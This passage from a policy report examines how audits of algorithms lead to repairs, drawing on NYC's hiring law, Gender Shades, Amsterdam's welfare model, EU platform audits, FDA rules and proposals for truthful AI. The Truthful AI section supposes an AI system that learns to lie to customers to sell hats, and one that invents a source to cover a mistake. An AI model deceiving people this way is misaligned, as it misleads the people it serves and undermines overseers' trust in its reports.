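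The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from it.

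Better enforcement would not fix the flaws in the published ratios. Even if the department had caught all 17 problems, employers could have corrected their reports and still published a pooled ratio based on the median, with the race of half the applicants unknown.

The law has changed little since the Comptroller's review, but the department has changed. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees, but does not amend Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official known for aggressive enforcement. The department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on decisions made by algorithms. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves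 towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws.

It is unclear whether the department has fined any employer under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025. The new research staff could begin by collecting every report in one place and asking large employers without a report which hiring tools they use and how heavily they rely on them.

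## Turning an audit finding into a repair

New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit but doesn't require them to fix the problems it finds. Whether a finding leads to a repair depends largely on who has the authority to stop the system, change it and decide whether the change worked.

Suppose an outcome audit finds that over the past year ClaimScore flagged 14% of correctly paid claimants with irregular earnings, above the 10% limit in the benefits office's contract. The office stopped payments to 400 of them while it investigated.

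### Who decides what

| Step | What it involves here | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Judge severity | Count the people affected, what they lost and whether it is still happening | The head of the office, with the auditor's own rating on record |
| Suspend or limit use | Keep paying flagged claimants until a caseworker has evidence | A named official who can act the same day without Fellgate's consent |
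| Find the cause | Check the data, target, threshold and caseworkers' decisions separately | Fellgate's engineers and the office's staff investigate, and the auditor checks their explanation |
| Choose a repair | Compare what each option costs and whom it affects | The office, once the engineers have worked out the consequences |
| Retest | Run the repaired system on claims that nobody used to design the repair | An independent assessor, using a pass mark from before the repair |
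| Tell people and keep records | Write to everyone affected, repay them and publish the result | The office, with an outside body entitled to check |

The office shouldn't always follow this order. The cleaner needs her money before anyone understands why the model flagged her, so the office should write to all affected claimants, including those who never appealed, as soon as it knows who they are.

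Limiting a system's use can be better than switching it off. Without ClaimScore, caseworkers would go back to choosing claims themselves, and their choices might be just as unfair. If the office keeps the scores but stops suspending payments, a wrongly flagged claimant faces only an investigation. People inconvenienced by a restriction should not be able to lift it without a test. British police forces in effect did so by complaining about the higher match threshold.

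The cause of an audit finding determines whether the repair should be technical or organisational. For example, if caseworkers treat a model's high score as proof, changing the rules they follow would do more good than improving the model.

The retest needs fresh claims because a bad repair can pass by luck. Suppose Fellgate's engineers try 20 new versions of the model on the same sample. None of them meets the limit, but each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If those chances are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version will pass, and the engineers will pick that one. On a new sample, it again has only a 5% chance of passing.

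### A repair that changed the target

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

The product predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. An ordinary accuracy evaluation could have missed the problem, because the product predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and his colleagues found it by comparing the scores with signs of illness in patients' records.

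"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. With the old target, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

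This is good evidence that the researchers had found the main cause. But it comes from rerunning the model on existing records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received help.

A wrong target also makes it harder to choose what information to give a model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to show that extra information can improve predictions of the stand-in while making the model worse at finding the people who need help. If the benefits office's target counts the office's mistakes as claimants' errors, giving ClaimScore more data might only make it better at predicting those mistakes.

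An organisation may be able to compare targets before it pays for a new model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the least biased of three targets (chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The benefits office could relabel a thousand old cases so that only claimants' own errors count, then check whether the gap between the groups shrinks.

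### Companies that researchers named, and companies they didn't

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, used photographs of members of parliament from six countries to test software that guesses a person's sex from their face. In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They named the companies publicly two months later.

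*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups. In the August 2018 test, darker-skinned women had the highest error rate in every product.

| Company | In Gender Shades? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
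|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions within about seven months, and their software became fairer and more accurate overall. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the improvement wasn't industry-wide. But nobody had tested those two products in 2017, so their gaps could also have been shrinking. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name.

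IBM's own retest shows why a company shouldn't be the only judge of its repair. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, so a customer who used every answer would have seen far more errors.

The repairs were also narrow. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019, by which time Amazon had also faced a public audit. In guessing sex, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. But in guessing age, which the earlier audits hadn't tested, the gaps were 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon.

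Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what outsiders publicly test. Age is also harder to guess, so audits may not explain all of the difference. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a company that has fixed one task has fixed the others.

Withdrawing a product is sometimes a better response than making it more accurate. Software that guesses sex can harm transgender and non-binary people even if it is equally accurate across skin types. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM later stopped making face recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier. Both decisions came after protests over the police killing of George Floyd had increased opposition to the technology, so they can't be attributed to the audit alone.

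### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had many advantages that other organisations lack. City officials wanted a fair system, consulted outside experts and tested repeatedly for bias. Their model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications for signs that they needed investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, which did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the model, Smart Check, from its first tests to its cancellation. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. For each group, the city calculated the *false positive share*, the percentage of all applicants in the group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread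 the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Dutch applicants fared worse on another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for them and 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants.

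Engineers tried to correct the bias by *reweighting* the training data. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between information associated with nationality and the need for an investigation.

Reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the engineers had not tried to fix. Before the live pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

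From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but investigations mostly increased, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. In November the city shelved the project.

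The pilot showed that the threshold was probably too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had been labelled as deserving investigation, whereas the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on such data will tend to predict problems too often. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The engineers had corrected for a pattern in old cases that applicants in summer 2023 may not have followed. The labels also depended on investigators' opinions about what deserved a closer look. Three months may have been too short to rule out chance.

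The pilot's design also made the result harder to interpret. Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same summer's applications. That comparison mattered because the old process had its own biases. For example, caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. If the city had randomly sent half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, it could have learned which was fairer. Even so, officials had the authority to stop the project after years of work, and they used it within three months of the pilot's end.

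### Platforms that have to answer their auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than New York's law by requiring a public response to bad findings. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether these companies meet the Act's obligations, such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining how they recommend posts, and assessing risks to elections and children. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each obligation.

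Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor also recommends changes. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, then gives the company one month to adopt an *audit implementation report* that sets out what it will do. The company can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

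Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) shows that auditors' findings lead to some repairs. The accounting firm EY examined 352 obligations across five Google services and gave 21 negative opinions. Google says it has fixed 18 of these problems, nine of which related to the previous year's audit.

Many of the changes were small. YouTube published a policy in the 16 official EU languages that had lacked it. Google Play had accidentally turned off an option for reporting illegal books in its Android app, and turned it back on. EY asked for clearer wording in three statements about risk, and Google went back to the wording it had used in 2023.

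Some repairs have not been independently tested. EY found that YouTube had failed to give priority to three of ten notices from *trusted flaggers*, organisations with official status for reporting illegal content. YouTube said it had improved its process in March 2025, but EY did not test the new process. The platforms also write their own implementation reports. The audit report that X (2025) published makes the company responsible for the accuracy of its implementation report, so outsiders may have to rely on X's word until the next audit.

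#### What changed between the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative opinions fell from 11% of the total in the first round to 6% in the second. The share for recommendation systems fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the obligation, to zero. But the share rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports and how to challenge the decision, and from zero to about 23% for the handling of trusted flaggers' notices.

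These figures don't measure how much the platforms improved, because four of the platforms in the second round were new to the audits and a negative opinion can disappear without a repair, as happened at X. KPMG, which audits platforms itself and has an interest in the audit system's reputation, found only limited evidence that repairs to the handling of illegal content reports would last.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to risks for society. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating the same obligations and might interpret them differently. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion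 on obligations under investigation.

Changing auditors is legal, and many audit regimes encourage it. But the timing looks bad, and only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services that had been through two rounds. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation in the second round.

Other auditors had also withheld opinions in the first round. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY skipped 14 of Facebook's obligations because of open investigations, and argues that nothing in the Act allows this. Holznagel also found that EY judged Facebook against the company's own definitions of vague legal terms, so Facebook could pass by following its own interpretation of the law.

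The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but Holznagel notes that EY did not treat this as a problem. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, though the algorithms create many of the risks the law is meant to reduce.

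*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It recommends that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. In research it cites, TikTok told users it had picked 34% of their videos because "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's explanations would not have known these were false.

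Opinions differ on whether the audits are working. A Commission official told MLex that the first round was largely a success and that many companies were already correcting themselves. But EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, which summarises civil society groups' comparison of the platforms' first two risk reports, found "no meaningful evolution" in how the platforms dealt with threats to public debate and elections.

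Both could be right, because translating a policy is much easier than making a recommendation system less divisive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises the first reports for containing too little information about the data and measures behind their claims. Without such measures, neither an auditor nor the public can tell whether a company has reduced a risk or only described it better.

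### Do audits cause the improvement?

A company may repair a system after an audit because the publicity embarrasses it, because it fears a regulator, or because it has just learned what was wrong. It might also have made the same repair without the audit. The existing cases rarely show which of these explanations applies.

The companies named in Gender Shades also received their results privately before publication, so they had both a warning and a description of the fault. This complicates the common use of the study as evidence that publicity prompts repairs. Kairos was not named, but it had responded publicly to the study and so knew about the problem. Its product still made errors on 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018. Being named may matter more than knowing about a fault, or Kairos, as a small company, may have needed more time.

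In the health-risk case, knowing what to fix seems to have mattered more than being named. The study did not name the manufacturer, but the company still worked with the researchers on a repair, and they could tell it exactly which part of the model to change. Amsterdam had a detailed account of its model's bias and fully intended to remove it, but the repair did not carry over to new applicants.

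The randomised Gujarat experiment is better evidence that legal pressure works, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the plants with the most to fear from the regulator. The DSA has not yet provided a similar test. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, but the fine was for breaches of transparency rules and followed the Commission's own investigation. The Commission's investigation of the risk assessments that FTI had criticised was still open.

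A regulator could test these explanations. Suppose it evaluates 300 hiring tools and finds minor faults in all of them. It tells 100 vendors nothing for six months, sends another 100 their results privately, and publishes the results of the remaining 100. It then retests every tool on fresh cases. Comparing the uninformed vendors with the privately informed ones would show the effect of knowing about a fault, and comparing the private group with the public one would show what publicity adds. To measure legal pressure, the regulator could give a random half of the informed vendors a repair deadline and a fine for missing it. It would have to exclude serious faults, because it should warn vendors about those immediately.

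Until someone runs such an experiment, the published cases probably make audits look more effective than they are. A company that fixes a fault has reason to announce it, and researchers who helped have reason to publish, but a company that ignores a private report usually says nothing. Suppose 100 audits find serious faults and 20 lead to a successful repair. If half of the successes but only 5% of the failures become public, readers will see ten successes and four failures, and could conclude that 71% of findings lead to a repair when the real figure is 20%.

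Amsterdam's failure became public in such detail because the city answered a records request and ran journalists' tests on data it could not legally hand over. Few organisations would do that voluntarily. A regulator could get a fairer picture by entering every serious finding in a public register, with a retest date, before anyone knows whether a repair will follow. The register would also show when a retest date had passed without a result.

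## Combined schemes for AI systems in general

Ordering a repair is easier if the rules already settle how much harm is too much, who measures it and what happens when harm passes that limit. Three proposals try to settle these questions in advance. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes that a government agency approve the most dangerous algorithms before anyone can sell them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private companies as regulators. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers train AI systems to be truthful and that independent bodies check what the systems tell people.

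Six questions help to compare such schemes:

- Which harm does the scheme cover?
- Who sets the acceptable level of harm?
- Which technical safeguard does the scheme assume?
- Who checks?
- What does anyone measure once the system is in use?
- What follows a failure?

A scheme that leaves one of these questions unanswered has a gap. New York's hiring law, for example, does not define what level of harm is acceptable. The table applies the questions to the three proposals and to American rules for AI in medical devices, which already require official review before many products go on sale.

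| | Tutt's agency | US medical device rules | Regulatory markets | Truthful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Injury, discrimination and other damage from complex algorithms | Harm to patients from unsafe or ineffective devices | Whatever a government chooses | False statements that an AI system could have avoided |
| Who sets the level | The agency | The regulator, largely product by product | The government | Left open: legislators, an industry body or a platform |
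| Safeguard assumed | Testing and, where possible, explainable design | The maker's design and testing, with agreed limits on updates | Whatever the private regulator requires or builds | Training for truthfulness |
| Who checks | The agency, with outside certifiers in milder cases | Government reviewers | Private regulators, whom the government checks | Certifiers before release, adjudicators afterwards |
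| Measured in use | Tutt gives little detail | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Results among each private regulator's clients | Statements that people challenge, and perhaps samples of conversations |
| After a failure | Legal sanctions for unapproved sale or use | Recall, or loss of permission to sell | Fines for the client; the private regulator can lose its licence | Penalties or loss of the certificate |
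| Tried so far | Only in particular industries | In force | In parts | The training, but not the institutions |

### Approval before sale

Tutt models his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell. He argues that machine-learning algorithms resemble drugs because both can work without anyone fully understanding how and can do serious harm that nobody predicted. Lawsuits after the harm are a poor remedy because a court may be unable to tell what caused it. If hiring software rejects too many women, for example, the cause might be a programmer's typo, biased training data or chance.

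Most algorithms would need no approval. The agency would sort them by design, complexity and potential for harm, and examine only the most worrying. Tutt's sample scale is based on complexity alone and runs from "white box" programs, which follow fixed instructions, to machines that can improve themselves. An agency that relied on this scale would miss simple systems that can do serious harm. ClaimScore, for example, could be a fairly simple model and still stop a cleaner's income for three months.

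The agency would set performance standards for the algorithms it examined. In Tutt's examples, hiring software would have to satisfy a version of the four-fifths rule, and a self-driving car would have to be shown, with 95% confidence, to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American traffic in 2012. The agency could also approve a self-driving system for motorways only and punish anyone who used it elsewhere. That would be stricter than the American rules for drugs, which generally let doctors prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses.

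Approval may take too long for software that changes every few weeks. To show that it met Tutt's own standard for cars, a manufacturer would need about 265 million miles of driving without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12 years to cover that distance. Even a car with half the permitted rate of fatal accidents would have only a 22% chance of covering it without one. It is unclear how much of this evidence would still count if the manufacturer then changed the software.

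Tutt answers critics mainly with the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, without testing whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and the following year Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale. In the early 1960s the agency delayed approving thalidomide for a year because the evidence looked weak. During that year it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries. Tutt expects algorithms to cause similar disasters and would rather have an agency for algorithms in place before they happen.

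This is a good reply to people who think approval is never worth the delay. It is less convincing for software, which can change after approval, while a drug's chemical formula stays the same. Tutt's standards could also be easier to test if they used more common events, such as injuries. His limit for injuries is 80 per 100 million miles, and a manufacturer could show that a car meets it by driving 3.75 million miles without one. But a car that rarely causes minor injuries could still have a rare fault that kills people.

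The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warns that an "FDA for AI" could lead to "check-box certification", which could distract from laws that regulators can already enforce, and that companies could gain too much influence over the agency. Tutt accepts that concentrating power in one agency carries the risk of company influence, but thinks the likely alternative is a patchwork of regulators that do little.

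### What the FDA does with medical AI

American practice is milder than Tutt's proposal. He had drug approval in mind, which usually requires controlled trials, but the FDA regulates medical AI as a device. The maker of a high-risk device needs *premarket approval* (PMA), which requires showing that the device is safe and effective. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually files a *510(k)* submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A third route, *De Novo*, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

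Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, so FDA clearance may mean that a product performs about as well as an older one, without a trial of whether it improves patients' outcomes. Other medical software gets no FDA review. The early version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance.

*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) argued that the FDA's traditional rules were too rigid and would probably keep more flexible, up-to-date algorithms off the market. Price wanted developers to disclose how they built their algorithms, so that hospitals, doctors and insurers could evaluate them too. The FDA would then have feedback from real use as well as the developer's application.

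The FDA has since partly solved the problem of updates with the *predetermined change control plan*. A company describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA approves the plan along with the product. The company can then make those changes without a new application. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) noted that this suits AI devices designed to evolve. The agency issued guidance on the plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

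Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every six months on scans from more hospitals. Before each release, it would have to show that the new version still finds at least 92% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 8% of healthy patients, both overall and in each age group. If the new version failed, hospitals would keep the old one. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to make a new submission to the FDA. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance covers all three routes to market and explains which changes still need a new submission.

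Tutt could reasonably cite these plans as proof that approval before sale can cope with changing software, but they have two limits. The company itself tests each new version, so updates get only a first-party check, even if a third party checked the original product. And although a plan removes the wait for officials, it doesn't shorten the tests. The stroke company can run 10,000 old scans in an afternoon, whereas the car manufacturer would still need its 265 million miles of driving.

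Monitoring after release is weaker than review before it. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about certain malfunctions. But if the software misses a stroke, the doctor may conclude that the scan was hard to read, and nobody files a report. The reports also can't provide an error rate, because they don't include the number of scans the software read correctly. Hospitals could estimate the rate by having specialists reread a random sample of scans, much as the benefits office can reinvestigate random claims.

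Products based on generative AI are harder still, because a patient can ask a chatbot almost anything and no fixed set of test questions will cover every case. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices, asking how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper classifies a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A tool that explains a leaflet to a patient would presumably rank low on both, and one that orders drugs without a doctor would rank high. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but asks the FDA to refine it.

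A discussion paper is not binding, and agreement seems some way off. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that teaching hospitals build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

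### Private regulators under licence

Hadfield and Clark doubt that any government agency could keep up with AI. They think officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for it, and that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to decide questions such as what counts as discrimination. They propose that governments set the goals and private regulators choose how to meet them. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

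A government would set an outcome, either as a number or as a principle. For example, it might require that benefits software flag no more than 10% of correctly paid claimants. It would then license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve this, and require every vendor to hire one. One regulator might investigate random claims every quarter, while another might build software that monitors the model continuously and pauses it when the flags look wrong. Fellgate could pick whichever was cheaper or less disruptive, and switch later.

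The private regulators would therefore compete on cost and convenience, while the government held them all to the same outcome. The government would measure results among each regulator's clients and could suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that fell short. Hadfield and Clark expect the chance of profit to attract engineers and investors who would never work for or invest in a public agency. Officials would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

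The scheme could also make it easier to sell AI across borders. If Canada accepted audits of a face recognition system's training data but the United Arab Emirates insisted on statistical tests of its outputs, a developer could hire one regulator licensed in both countries. Each country would still set its own target. The two governments would not need to agree on a common standard, and Hadfield and Clark consider such agreement unlikely for most uses of AI.

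A private regulator could win customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments must therefore check results and be willing to revoke licences. Rivals would also have a reason to expose a regulator that cheats. The threat of losing a licence works only if the government catches lenient regulators often enough. If leniency brings a regulator an extra £500,000 a year and losing its licence would cost it £4 million, the government needs a more than one-in-eight chance of catching it each year to make leniency unprofitable.

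Gujarat already had the power to ban dishonest assessors when false reports were common, which suggests that such a power is not enough. The reforms that made the reports more accurate also stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. In regulatory markets, companies would still choose their regulators, so the government would have to rely mostly on its own measurements.

Hadfield and Clark cite two cases as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the checks it left to others. Private regulation would shift some costs to industry, but the government would still need its own experts and a secure budget. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model can't create the political will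 to regulate.

Hadfield and Clark's scheme has a more basic difficulty when the harm is too rare to count. Wrongful flags are common enough to reveal a bad regulator within months, but a government can't wait for outcomes when the risk is that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. They apply the scheme to that risk too, and would have a panel of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. This may be the best option available, but officials would again be judging methods, which Hadfield and Clark think they do badly. Competition may also fail if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, because they could not support many regulators.

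Nobody appears to have tried the complete model. Private certifiers already check medical devices in Europe. California will recognise independent verification organisations but doesn't require AI companies to hire one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would still have to create the licensing systems, outcome measures and legal duty to buy regulation.

### Standards for truthful AI

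Evans and colleagues concentrate on the harm from AI systems that make false claims. For example, a company might train an AI system to sell hats by rewarding it for every sale. If false claims sell more hats, the system may learn to make them, even though nobody asked it to lie. It could then talk to millions of people and tell each one whatever is most likely to convince them.

Evans and colleagues call a system *truthful* if it mostly avoids false statements, and *honest* if it states only what it believes. They would base the standard on truthfulness, because outsiders can compare a statement with the facts but may be unable to tell what a model believes. An honesty standard would also permit false claims that a model had been trained to believe. For example, if training led a retailer's model to believe that the retailer's hats block all ultraviolet light, the model could tell every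 customer so without violating the standard.

Since no system is always right, the standard would forbid only *negligent falsehoods*, statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. Suppose Fellgate's agent tells the cleaner that she has 60 days to appeal, when the limit is 30. Evaluators would look up the rule and might give the statement an accuracy score of 0.05 out of 1. Comparison systems with the same information would also score it. If they gave it 0.10 and the pass mark was 0.20, the statement would be negligent. If the limit had changed an hour earlier and none of the systems could have had that information, they might give it 0.90, and Fellgate would not be at fault.

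The cleaner would not have to prove that she missed the deadline or that anyone meant to deceive her, though existing laws might require such proof. The standard would also become stricter as the comparison systems improved. But if all the systems make the same mistake, none of them looks negligent. Evaluators could build their own comparison system, though building one for every subject would be expensive.

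The technical part of the proposal is to train models to be truthful. Models that learn by imitating text from the internet also learn common misconceptions. When researchers asked GPT-3, a leading model of the time, what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Developers could choose more reliable training texts, have the model look up facts in trusted sources, and reward answers that careful human judges rate as true.

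Two kinds of institution would then check the results. *Certifiers* would test a system before release, and *adjudicators* would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Each could catch problems that the other would miss. If a system makes one negligent false statement in every 1,000 answers, a certifier would need thousands of test questions to measure the rate, and those questions may not resemble what people ask. Adjudicators would see real conversations, but usually only those in which someone noticed a problem. Evans and colleagues also suggest searching a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, if the users agree.

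Certifiers could also test how a system behaves after a mistake. They might ask the agent where it found the 60-day limit and whether an expert would agree. A system that corrects itself is much less dangerous than one that invents a source to defend its answer. Evans and colleagues think it may be realistic to require that a system never lie to cover up an error, even though nobody can guarantee that it will never make one.

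Any body that rules on truth could be used for censorship, a risk that Evans and colleagues compare to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic judges. Later judges might follow their rulings, or use AI systems that had learned from those rulings, and a political decision would then be treated as official fact.

To prevent this, Evans and colleagues would let an AI system express almost any view as long as it made the uncertainty clear. It could argue that the earth is flat if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Adjudicators would rely on evidence more than on earlier rulings and would reopen old decisions. Several separate bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, would be harder for one group to take over. The standards would apply only to AI systems and would not restrict what people say.

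These are sensible protections, but a government that wanted to control AI speech could leave them out and keep the testing. China already has parts of such a system. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which developers keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The regulation behind this standard covers discrimination and violence, but also requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". The test measures refusals and doesn't judge whether answers are true, but it shows that a state can set a pass mark for what AI may discuss.

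Evaluators may also know too little to judge a system's claims. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would beat AI on almost any question, but that assumption is no longer safe in every field. Evaluators whom the system outperforms must either trust its claims or reject some that are true. Evans and colleagues expected this and suggested that people could work with AI systems they already trust to judge the others, but that only helps if someone has established that the trusted systems are truthful.

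Developers now commonly use human feedback and trusted sources to make their models more accurate. However, no country appears to have the proposed bodies that would certify AI systems as truthful and rule on negligent falsehoods. Evans and colleagues called for small experiments in a narrow field before anyone writes general laws. Benefits advice would be a good place to start. Most of the answers are in published rules, so adjudicators would have little room to impose their politics. The stakes are also high, because someone given a wrong deadline can lose their home.

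## Combined schemes for the most capable models

Nobody can look up whether a new AI model would help someone make a nerve agent, the way an adjudicator can look up the deadline for a benefits appeal. Two American schemes from 2026 rely partly on outside audits to answer such questions about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Illinois passed a law in July that will require the audits, and six large AI companies promised them in a September accord with the White House.

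### Why frontier models are hard to certify

ClaimScore only scores claims, so a tester can sample the kind it will receive. A frontier model might write software for one customer and answer medical questions for the next, and its developer can't list everything people will use it for next year. Its faults also spread to other companies' products. By the reasoning in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), if Fellgate built its benefits agent on a frontier model, an audit of Fellgate would be fully credible only if someone had also audited that model.

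The model also keeps changing. Even without retraining it, the developer may give it a new tool, relax a filter or rewrite its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift* and warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer also runs many models at once, including research versions that only its staff use and versions with fewer restrictions for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the public product could miss the riskiest model.

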